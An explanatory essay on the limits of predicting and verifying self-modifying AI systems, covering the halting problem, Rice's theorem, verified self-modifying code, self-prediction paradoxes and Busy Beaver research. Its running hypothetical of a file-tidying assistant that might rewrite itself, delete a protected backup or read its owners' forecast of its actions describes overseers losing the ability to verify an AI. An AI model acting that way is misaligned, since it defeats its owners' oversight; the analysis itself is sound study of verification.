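# Predicting self-modifying AI systems and verifying the safety rules they are given

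## What it means to predict, verify and self-modify

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can change the code, instructions or learned numbers that govern its own behaviour. Two fields of computer science bear on how well anyone can predict what such a program will do. Computability theory, which Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing founded in the 1930s, establishes what no program can work out about programs in general. Formal verification is the practice of proving that a particular program does what its designers require. The theorems of computability hold only under exact conditions, so they don't make verification hopeless, though writers on AI safety sometimes cite them as if they did.

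Suppose a company has an AI assistant that tidies its files, writes small scripts to do so, and can edit its own code. The assistant must never delete the backup. Predicting the assistant means working out exactly what it will do, for example at noon tomorrow. Verifying the rule means determining whether the assistant will ever delete the backup, on any day and with any files. The owners could also settle for an estimate of how likely a deletion is.

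Prediction and verification can each succeed without the other. If the assistant runs under an account that has no permission to change anything in the backup folder, and the operating system enforces permissions correctly, we can know that the backup is safe from the assistant without predicting any of its actions. An estimate can also be good without being a proof. If the assistant leaves the backup alone in 3,000 independent test runs, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it deletes the backup in fewer than about one run in 1,000. At a million runs a day, that limit still allows about a thousand deletions daily, and it holds only while the real runs resemble the test runs.

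### Rules, checkers and changes

A specification is a rule precise enough for a machine to check whether a given action breaks it. "Never delete the backup" is not yet a specification, because it leaves unclear whether overwriting the backup with an empty file, or encrypting it and losing the key, counts as deleting it. "Do not harm a human" is much further from being one. Verification is a proof that a system, or a mathematical model of it, meets its specification. Even a correct proof doesn't guarantee that the specification captures what the owners cared about.

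A checker is a program that reads another program and approves or rejects it. It is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects one that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A property is decidable if some checker for it is sound and complete and always finishes.

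A system self-modifies when it changes its own code, its prompts (the written instructions that steer a language model), its tools or its weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training), or when it builds the system that replaces it. The resulting system is called the successor. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses "self-modification" more narrowly, for changes that disguise a program's code without altering its underlying algorithm, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. It distinguishes this from self-improvement, which tunes a program to its task, and from recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. Under recursive self-improvement, most of the source code may disappear from one generation to the next, so that the system is in effect building a different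 system with the same goals. For verification, it matters little whether a program edits itself or builds a replacement, because in both cases the program that runs next has not been examined.

### The program that does the opposite

The classic limit on checkers concerns a very plain property, whether a program ever stops. Strachey (1965) set out the proof in a short letter to *The Computer Journal*, having forgotten the details of one that Turing gave in conversation in a railway carriage in 1953. Suppose someone has written a checker T that reads any program, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer can then write a routine P that contains T:

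```
P:   run T on P
     if the output is "stops", loop forever
     if the output is "runs forever", stop
```

P loops forever if T outputs "stops" and stops if T outputs "runs forever". T is wrong about P either way, so no such T exists. P needs access to its own text, which it can get because, as the logician Stephen Kleene proved, a program in any general-purpose programming language can obtain a copy of itself.

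The proof shows that no single method can be right about every program, but P itself can still be predicted. If an actual checker finishes on P, anyone can read its output and know that P will do the opposite. Another checker might well get P right, but it would fail on a program built the same way around that checker.

We can still confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to an AI assistant that submits small programs to a gatekeeper. For the rule "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no procedure confirms every case of compliance. For two other rules, no procedure confirms every case of compliance, and none confirms every violation. One requires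 a published report to read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received, and the other requires that every customer eventually gets an answer.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A gatekeeper can watch the program run for a million steps and see nothing wrong.

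### From stopping to any behaviour

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the same limit extends from stopping to every semantic property, except those that all programs have or that none has. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text reads. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it ever outputs a 7. A checker can decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines by counting them, because that is a property of the text.

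The theorem follows from the halting problem. Let S be the property, and suppose that a program which loops forever without output lacks S. (If it has S, the same argument works for "not S".) Let B be some program that has S. For any program A, we can write a new program C that runs A, discards its output, and then behaves exactly like B. If A stops, C behaves like B and has S. If A never stops, C loops forever without output and lacks S. Applying a checker for S to the text of C would therefore show whether A stops, and no checker can do that for every A. It follows that no checker can decide for every program whether it deletes the backup, or whether it does harm.

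Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, concluded from Rice's theorem that alignment should come from an AI's architecture rather than from a test after the fact. They also proposed a constraint that makes every model reach a final state in finitely many steps. This makes it possible to check any single run by waiting for it to end, but Rice had already proved that no general checker exists even for programs that always finish. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run program A for *n* steps, and output 1 if A has stopped by then and 0 if not. This program finishes on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 is equivalent to deciding whether A halts, which is the halting problem.

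### What a formal system leaves unproved

Gödel's incompleteness theorems also limit what someone can achieve by looking for proofs instead of a universal checker. The theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can recognise. By the first theorem, if such a system is consistent (it contains no proof of both a statement and its negation) and includes a modest amount of arithmetic, then some statements in its language have neither a proof nor a disproof in it. By the second, which needs slightly more arithmetic, such a system contains no proof of its own consistency.

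In the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson derives a version of the first incompleteness theorem from the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proved no falsehoods and settled every statement. To learn whether a program halts, we could check all possible proofs one by one until we found a proof that it halts or a proof that it runs forever. We would always find one, because the system settles every statement, and its conclusion would be true, because the system proves no falsehoods. But no procedure can decide halting for every program, so no such system exists.

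The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a statement with no proof in one system has a proof in others, trivially in the system that adds it as an axiom. Gödel therefore did not find truths that nobody can ever prove, as many readers believe. The theorems also do not apply to some useful theories. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. The second theorem causes more trouble than the first for self-modifying systems, because it and the related Löb's theorem obstruct a machine that must prove its successor's reasoning sound before switching to it.

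### One program is easier than all programs

*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, a forum post, argued that no agent could reliably tell how an agent makes decisions from its code, even when the code is its own. Commenters replied that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. It is still easy to prove that a particular program, such as one consisting of "return 0", halts. Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), which check each step of a formal proof, accept only programs that are certain to halt. Rice made the same point about particular cases in 1953: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

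Practical checkers mostly give up completeness. A type checker, the part of a compiler that looks for mismatched data, rejects some programs that would have run without error, and programmers rewrite them until they pass. Automatic provers have established that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. The theorems become a practical problem when a checker has to judge any program it is given, especially one designed to defeat it. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on self-referential adversaries, and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". That is good news for the assistant's owners as long as they choose how the program is written, but they lose that control once the assistant rewrites itself.

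The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finitely many states and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. Given enough time, a checker can therefore decide everything about the machine by running it and recording each state. But a memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states, which soon becomes too many to check. Four bytes (32 bits) allow about 4.3 billion states, which a checker covering a billion states per second can finish in under five seconds. Eight bytes allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take the same checker about 585 years. One kilobyte (8,192 bits) allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

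These numbers are upper limits. Many programs reach only a tiny share of their possible states, and model checking, which automatically examines every reachable state of a finite model, relies on that. But Pérez-Acle proved that if a rule covers only the first T steps of a program, a checker that is always correct must still take essentially T steps on some programs.

### A program that rewrites itself is still a program

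Self-modification adds no further kind of undecidability. Turing's universal machine, which Aaronson describes in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, is one fixed machine that can run any program stored in its memory as data. If the program's text changes during the run, the machine still fetches and executes whatever instruction comes next. So asking whether a self-rewriting assistant will ever delete the backup is the same as asking whether a fixed interpreter, started on certain data, will ever delete it. Every limit and every method of proof that applies to ordinary programs therefore applies to the assistant too.

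Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, showed that a fixed program can simulate a self-modifying one in at most a constant multiple of the original time. They compared an idealised computer whose program is fixed with one that keeps its program in memory and can overwrite it. On the second computer, each instruction carried a fixed address, so a program had to alter its own instructions to reach an unlimited number of memory cells. Their fixed program copies the second computer's entire memory, including the instructions, into an array and then executes the instructions one at a time. Motivated by malware, Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud (2009) proved a related result in *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs*, that a self-modifying program can be mechanically rewritten as one that never modifies itself.

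The same approach works for other forms of self-modification. When training changes a neural network's weights, the weights are data, and the code that multiplies them can stay fixed. If a system builds its successor on another computer, the description covers both computers. The description must also include every input to the rewriting. For an assistant that edits itself based on what it reads on the internet, the interpreter is fixed but much of its data is unknown.

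Self-modification does change how long a proof stays useful. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, pointed out that existing verification methods consistently assumed that the code in memory never changes. If the assistant edits itself on Monday night, a proof about Monday's code remains valid for that code but no longer applies to the program that is running. The results of the 3,000 test runs become outdated in the same way.

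Shao and colleagues' remedy is to treat code as data in the proof as well. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) applies this idea to a compiler that translates a program into machine code during the run and then jumps into that code. The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. Here the invariant is that the machine code in memory is equivalent to the source program and that the processor has reached the matching point in that code. Myreen proved that the code generator establishes the invariant and that every step of the source program preserves it, so the result covers machine code that did not exist when Myreen finished the proof.

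It took a lot of work for a source language of eight instructions, partly because a processor may keep executing a stored copy of old instructions after the memory has changed. Sixteen years later, this still takes specialist skill. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a tool for machine-checked proofs about real code that alters parts of its own instructions. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program, but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs running software.

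Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no proof of this kind could cover a general AI. The paper treats self-modification as an operation that turns each program into the next, and proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program now certified as safe, whether the next version will be safe too. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, here applied to the property of staying safe through a modification. The paper also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can hold a lasting certificate. This does not follow, because the lack of a method that works for all systems does not rule out a proof for a particular one. The forum post made much the same mistake, but this paper makes it despite granting that one can verify a single fixed system at a single moment.

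A certificate can also remain valid while a system changes. For example, a program might replace its main routine every night with any other routine, while a fixed last line doubles the whole number the routine returns and prints the result. Nobody can predict what the program will print next month, but it will never print an odd number. The proof requires only that no routine can print directly or alter the last line. That is hard to guarantee for a capable system with access to its own machine.

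## A machine that reads the forecast about itself

A machine has a card slot and a lamp. At noon, someone inserts a card forecasting whether the lamp will be on (1) or off (0) one minute later. The machine reads the card, then leaves the lamp off for a 1 and turns it on for a 0. No card can be correct, even though the machine is a simple deterministic circuit that anyone may inspect. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable relies on the same reversal.

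Rummens and Cuypers (2009) put the problem into equations in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. Let P be the forecast and A the act. The forecaster needs P = A, but the machine makes A = not-P, so the forecaster has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. Knowing more about the circuit does not help. The outcome is still certain. If the forecaster writes 0 whenever the equation has no solution, the lamp will go on, and everyone who knows this habit can predict it, including the forecaster, who cannot put that prediction on the card.

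An outsider who doesn't tell the machine its forecast avoids this difficulty. The starting conditions and the laws of nature already determine both P and A. The outsider's separate prediction, P\*, can equal A because it doesn't affect what the machine does. The difficulty arises because the machine reverses the forecast on its card, whereas a machine that copied its card would make either forecast come true.

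### The debate over self-prediction

Philosophers came to this problem through the question of free will. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that no physical predictor can fully predict its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments concern information: a machine cannot hold a complete description of itself that includes the act of describing. The third uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a computer that returns an error message to every mathematical question, which would make its response easy to predict.

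Donald MacKay, writing mostly in the 1960s, considered forecasts of a person's choice that hold only as long as that person does not believe them. He concluded that the choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. This conclusion requires a true forecast to hold whether or not the person has seen or believed it. But seeing and believing a forecast are among the causes of what people do, so a forecast can be true and still depend on whether the person saw or believed it. This objection seems logically decisive to me, but it does not refute MacKay's practical point that there may be no forecast the person could correctly accept.

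Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that a choice can be unpredictable even if no prediction is announced. His chooser knows all the predictor's data, can work out its consequences in time, and cares more about defying a prediction than about which option it gets. If the data implied that the chooser would take a particular option, the chooser would work that out and take another, so the data would have implied something false. Scriven concluded that accurate data cannot imply any prediction of the choice. He considered this worse than having to keep a forecast secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." The argument also applies if the chooser is a computer.

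Lewis and Richardson's 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, which includes the chooser's reconstruction of the predictor's work, so the more one side calculates, the more the other has to. The prediction stands if the chooser runs out of time, but if the predictor does, the chooser has only a guess to defy. Lewis and Richardson accepted that every predictor has some chooser who escapes it, but not that a single chooser could escape every possible predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time does not rescue the argument, because neither side would ever finish if the predictor had unlimited time too.

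This is a good objection to Scriven, but it does not affect the lamp, which has nothing to reconstruct. Rummens and Cuypers make the forecaster commit to a printed answer at a fixed time before the act, which leaves the machine time to read the answer and do the opposite. They also reject Scriven's conclusion that the data imply nothing, because the data can imply the act even if nobody involved can derive it without changing it. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) also disputes that the paradox makes a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable.

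### Forecasts that survive publication

Economists had met the problem earlier. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast can still come true after publication. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) restates the 1954 result using a response function, which maps each published forecast to the outcome it produces.

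Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a share *p* of drivers will take a bridge, and the share who take it after seeing the forecast is f(p) = 1 − 0.5p. If the service publishes 0.5, three quarters of the drivers take the bridge. If it publishes 0.9, only 55% do. The forecast comes true when p = 1 − 0.5p, which gives p = 2/3.

Such a forecast exists whenever f is continuous and both forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because f is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals its own outcome. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

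The forecaster does not have to reach the fixed point by trial and error. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), correcting the philosopher Roger Buck, who had thought their theorem required successive corrections to converge. In the bridge example they do converge, with 0.5 leading to 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.6875, and so on towards 2/3. With f(p) = 1 − p they don't, because a first forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.7, then back to 0.3, forever, yet a forecast of 0.5 is still correct. The same example shows a gap in Scriven's claim that a chooser can defeat a forecast of "*r* per cent of the time" by acting 100 − *r* per cent of the time. If the forecast is 50%, acting this way makes it correct.

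Suppose a machine follows the rule "act if and only if *p* is below 0.5", where *p* is the published probability that it acts. Any forecast below 0.5 makes the machine certain to act, and any other forecast makes it certain not to. The actual probability of acting jumps from 1 to 0 at *p* = 0.5 without ever equalling *p*, so no forecast is correct.

Scriven raised this objection against Simon's work on elections. Suppose 52% of voters favour a candidate, but 4% of the electorate switch to the other side if a published forecast has the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% then produces a result of 48%, and any other forecast produces 52%, so no published forecast can be correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel for the view that real social reactions are rarely continuous enough for the theorem to apply. A large crowd's reaction may be nearly continuous because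 people switch at different points, but a program with one threshold changes its behaviour abruptly. The theorem is therefore least useful for the kind of machine at issue here.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole response function to find it, including how much people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

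### Randomising across the jump

A forecaster who randomises can do better. Consider the machine that acts only when the forecast is below 0.5. If the forecaster publishes 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the machine acts only after 0.49. It therefore acts half the time, which matches the average forecast of 0.5.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts in this way, even if the response has jumps. Calibrated forecasts match what happens on average. Forecasters can learn a suitable mixture from repeated trials without knowing the response function, and the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials. The guarantee covers checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, but not a check that separates 0.49 from 0.51, which would immediately reveal that the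 machine acts every time the forecast is 0.49.

Calibrated forecasts can also be nearly worthless. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. Choosing randomly between 0.5 and a slightly higher number, in the right proportions, gives calibrated forecasts, but their average squared error is about 0.25, the largest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 is slightly wrong, since the event happens 1% of the time, but the average squared error is only 0.01.

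*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies randomisation to programs that query an oracle about one another. In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical component that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. The programs in this paper can also flip coins, and they can query the oracle about whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. A reflective oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

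Suppose M queries the oracle with this question about itself, with *p* = 0.5, and outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* is below 0.5, M outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes, which would make *x* equal to 1. If *x* is above 0.5, the oracle should always answer no, which would make *x* equal to 0. Only *x* = 0.5 is consistent, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that every reflective oracle must answer such a machine this way.

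Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once, provided each program finishes with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. Their proof uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows a function to take a range of values at a single point. The threshold machine's response drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5. Allowing every value in between at that point fills the gap with a vertical line, and the diagonal must cross it.

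The same construction works for two programs that read each other's code. In the game of Matching Pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both programs were deterministic and could predict each other, the loser would always switch, so no pair of choices would be stable. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to let players reason about one another's strategies without an infinite regress. But the oracle's answer about M is a coin flip, so it doesn't help an outsider predict what M will do next.

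### What it costs to predict oneself

Self-prediction is also hard for a machine that has no rule to defy forecasts. Lloyd argued in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that decision-makers cannot in general predict their own decisions, whether or not the process is deterministic. Lloyd models a "decider" as a program that reads a decision problem and answers yes or no, or never answers. An adaptation of the halting proof shows that no program can predict what every decider will do on every problem.

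But real decisions have deadlines. As *Free agency and determinism* (2021) explains, Lloyd accepts that a program can predict all deciders that have a time limit by running each one until the limit. No general method can be much faster, because a decider could run such a predictor on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicted. Lloyd concluded that deciders cannot know their decisions beforehand without "effectively simulating the entire decision-making process".

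As with halting, some cases can be easy to predict, such as a decider that counts to a million and then always answers yes. The limit also applies to steps of computation rather than elapsed time, so if the file-tidying assistant is deterministic, its owners could run an exact copy on a computer ten times as fast and see its decision early. The copy would need the same inputs, and the owners would have to prevent the original from learning the result.

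The physicist David Wolpert derived limits that do not depend on computation. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) considers devices that are part of the universe they draw conclusions about. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) treats observation, prediction, control and memory as forms of an inference device. Roughly, someone sets up such a device for a question and it answers yes or no. Every device fails on some question, such as whether its own answer will be "no", because either answer would be wrong.

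Wolpert's results assume nothing about the laws of physics. They would hold in a finite universe without chaos, and for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. *Physical limits of inference* also proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, the counterpart of a universal Turing machine. These results guarantee that a device will fail on some question, but they don't determine how many useful questions it can answer. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of an astronomer forecasting Jupiter's orbit. The calculations are physical events, and gravity has unlimited range, so they affect the orbit, but far too weakly to spoil the forecast. An assistant that can read its owners' files, however, may find their forecast of its next action, and reading it could change what the assistant does.

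## Turing machines with five and six states

A Turing machine started on a blank tape receives no input, so it cannot read a forecast of its own behavior, and its program alone determines everything it does. Some of these programs fit on one line, yet no one has been able to predict whether they stop.

The machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and it is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads one cell. A table then gives, for the current state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. With five states the table has ten entries, which researchers write like this:

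`1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA`

The first entry, 1RB, applies when the machine is in state A and reads a 0. It means "write 1, move right, go to state B". The dashes mark a missing entry, and the machine halts when it reaches that entry, after 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989.

The Busy Beaver number S(n), which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether each n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. Since halting is undecidable, no program can compute S(n) for every n. Some individual values can still be proved, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely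 hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

### Deciding 181 million machines

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that S(5) is 47,176,870, so the 1989 machine is the winner. They worked through bbchallenge, an online collaboration in which most contributors have no academic post. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly newsletter.

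There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, but most differ only in entries that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, tries every way of filling that entry, and repeats the process for each resulting machine. If a machine never halts, the proof leaves its remaining entries blank. The proof also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

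The collaboration wrote programs called deciders, which output "halts", "never halts" or "unknown" and always finish. They are sound but not complete, so the theorem about halting does not rule them out. A decider that detects loops settled about 97% of the machines. Four others, based on closed sets, settled 6,011,759 more. Another 183 machines halted after long runs, and 24 reduced to machines that already had a proof. The last 13 each needed their own proof. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before entering an endless loop, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

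A closed set is a collection of configurations, where a configuration consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the state. To prove that a machine never halts, it is enough to find a set that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and has no way out, meaning that one step from any member always leads to another member. Take this three-state machine:

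| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | halt | write 1, move right, go to A |

The machine sweeps back and forth over a growing block of 1s. It never repeats a configuration, and each sweep is longer than the last, so a search for loops finds nothing. Now consider all configurations in which the 1s form a single unbroken block and one of these conditions holds:

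- The state is A, and the head is on the block or on the first 0 to its right. (The blank starting tape counts as an empty block.)
- The state is B, the block is not empty, and the head is on the block or on the first 0 to its left.
- The state is C, and the head is on a 1.

Checking the five instructions in the table shows that none leads out of this set. For instance, when B reads the 0 to the left of the block, it writes a 1 and moves right onto a cell that already holds a 1, so C starts on a 1. The machine halts only if C reads a 0, and the set contains no such configuration. The proof does not require working out where the head will be at step one million. The set can include configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes it easy to describe. The set is an invariant, like the one in Myreen's proof about the compiler.

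A suitable set can take a long search to find, but it is quick to check. For 40 of the hardest machines, the formal proof therefore starts from a set found in advance and only checks it, so readers don't have to trust the program that found it.

In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys formalised the whole five-state proof in Coq, including the enumeration. It now runs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq has to read only the 121 lines that define the machines and state the theorem. Brady's proof for four states, by contrast, had relied on reading "voluminous printouts" of the last undecided machines.

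### Six states and the Antihydra

With six states, the same enumeration gives about 33 billion machines, and even those that halt may run too long to simulate step by step. In June 2025, mxdys found one that halts only after more steps than the value of a tower of N twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), where N is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

Shawn Ligocki, another member of the collaboration, explained in a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* how such machines work. They compute a fast-growing function of a number on the tape, then divide the result and check the remainder. They halt on one particular remainder and otherwise repeat the cycle with the new number. The function is essentially a multiplication for the five-state winner and a tower of powers for the six-state record holder. Their runs are long because the halting remainder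 happened not to come up for several rounds.

Antihydra is a six-state machine that may never halt. Its table is `1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA`. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, compares such a table to describing a pocket calculator by its transistors. The calculation that Antihydra carries out is much easier to state, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives it as a short program. Start with h = 8 and a counter c = 0. If h is even, add 2 to c, and if h is odd, subtract 1. Then replace h with 3h/2, rounded down. Halt if c ever reaches −1. The first five steps are:

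| Step | h | Parity | New c | New h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 | 60 |

At this point the machine has taken 2,128 steps, and its tape holds seven 1s, a 0 and fifty-six 1s. Antihydra halts if and only if the count of odd numbers in the sequence ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. Whether this happens is a question similar to the Collatz conjecture, a famously hard problem about another sequence with different rules for odd and even numbers.

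If the parities behaved like fair coin flips, the counter would go up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability, rising by half a unit per step on average. Let r be the probability that it ever falls one unit below its current value. Half the time it falls on the first step. Otherwise it goes up by 2 and must then fall three units, which has probability r³. So r = ½ + ½r³, and the relevant solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To reach −1 from c, the counter must fall c + 1 units, so the probability of ever halting would be about 0.618 to the power of c + 1.

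This probability is 62% at the start and 2% after the five steps above. Contributors have followed the rule for 2³⁸ steps, by which time c is above 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. The estimated probability of halting after that has more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

This isn't a proof, because the rule isn't random. The starting number, 8, determines every parity, and nobody has shown that a long enough run with too many odd numbers can't occur later. The wiki connects the question to Kurt Mahler's old open problem about the powers of 3/2. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that poor probabilistic models can give a 100% chance of halting for machines that provably never halt. I'd bet on Antihydra running forever at almost any odds, but the remaining doubt is whether the coin-flip model fits, and the 28 billion zeros don't measure that.

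### How far AI has reduced the list

Finding S(6) requires settling Antihydra and every other undecided six-state machine. BusyBeaverWiki records 1,314 undecided machines on 29 January 2026 and 608 on 30 October. The October figure counts each group of equivalent machines, where settling one settles the rest, as a single machine. Without that grouping, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page gives 1,303. Part of the fall to 608, especially in April, came from recognising more machines as equivalent.

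More than half of the year's fall came in September and October. The September newsletter, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), called the increasing use of AI solvers a large factor in that month's progress but gave no count of the machines that AI settled. AI was not the only cause. In February, for example, contributors settled 100 machines, many of them with new simulation methods and an existing decider.

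*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a different approach, taken by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge. Their system, based on the language model Gemini, proposes arithmetic rules for a machine's behaviour and then proves them in Lean. It may revise the rules, but not the machine's definition or starting configuration, so it can't succeed by changing the problem. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* that the system found and proved exact rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Like Antihydra, these machines now have short, correct descriptions, but it is still unknown whether any of them halts.

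### Machines that the usual axioms cannot settle

Antihydra may have a proof that nobody has found yet. For some larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), cannot prove either that the machine halts or that it runs forever. One can build a machine that searches all possible ZFC proofs and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever. But a ZFC proof that it runs forever would also prove that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. ZFC also cannot prove that the machine halts, because that conclusion would be false, provided that ZFC proves no falsehoods about programs.

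If such a machine has n states, ZFC cannot prove the value of S(n) either, because if it could, running the machine for S(n) steps would be enough to prove that the machine never halts.

The hard part is making the machine small. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published one with 7,910 states in 2016, and the record stood at 432 in August 2025. It then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The discoverers of the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, and its formal proof in Rocq was written with the help of Claude. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine found with GPT-6 Astra, but it does not break the ZFC record because it concerns a different set theory, New Foundations.

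The smallest n for which ZFC cannot determine BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it was at most 20, and after the six-state record of 2025 he suggested 7, 8 or 9. Anyone who accepts that ZFC is consistent can still confidently predict that the 215-state machine will run forever.

### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram argued that many very simple programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is essentially no quicker way to find out what they do than to run them step by step. Lloyd proved a related theorem about deciders, that no general method can predict them much faster than they run.

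The book's website, Wolfram Science, discusses a rule similar to Antihydra's that replaces an even n with 5n/2 and an odd n with (n + 1)/2. Only 642 of the starting values up to 10,000 lead to a repeating sequence. The others appear to grow forever, and the site explains this by assuming, as in the estimate for Antihydra, that odd and even numbers come up at random.

Irreducibility limits how fast one can compute a program's course, but it doesn't rule out proving whether the program will ever do a particular thing.

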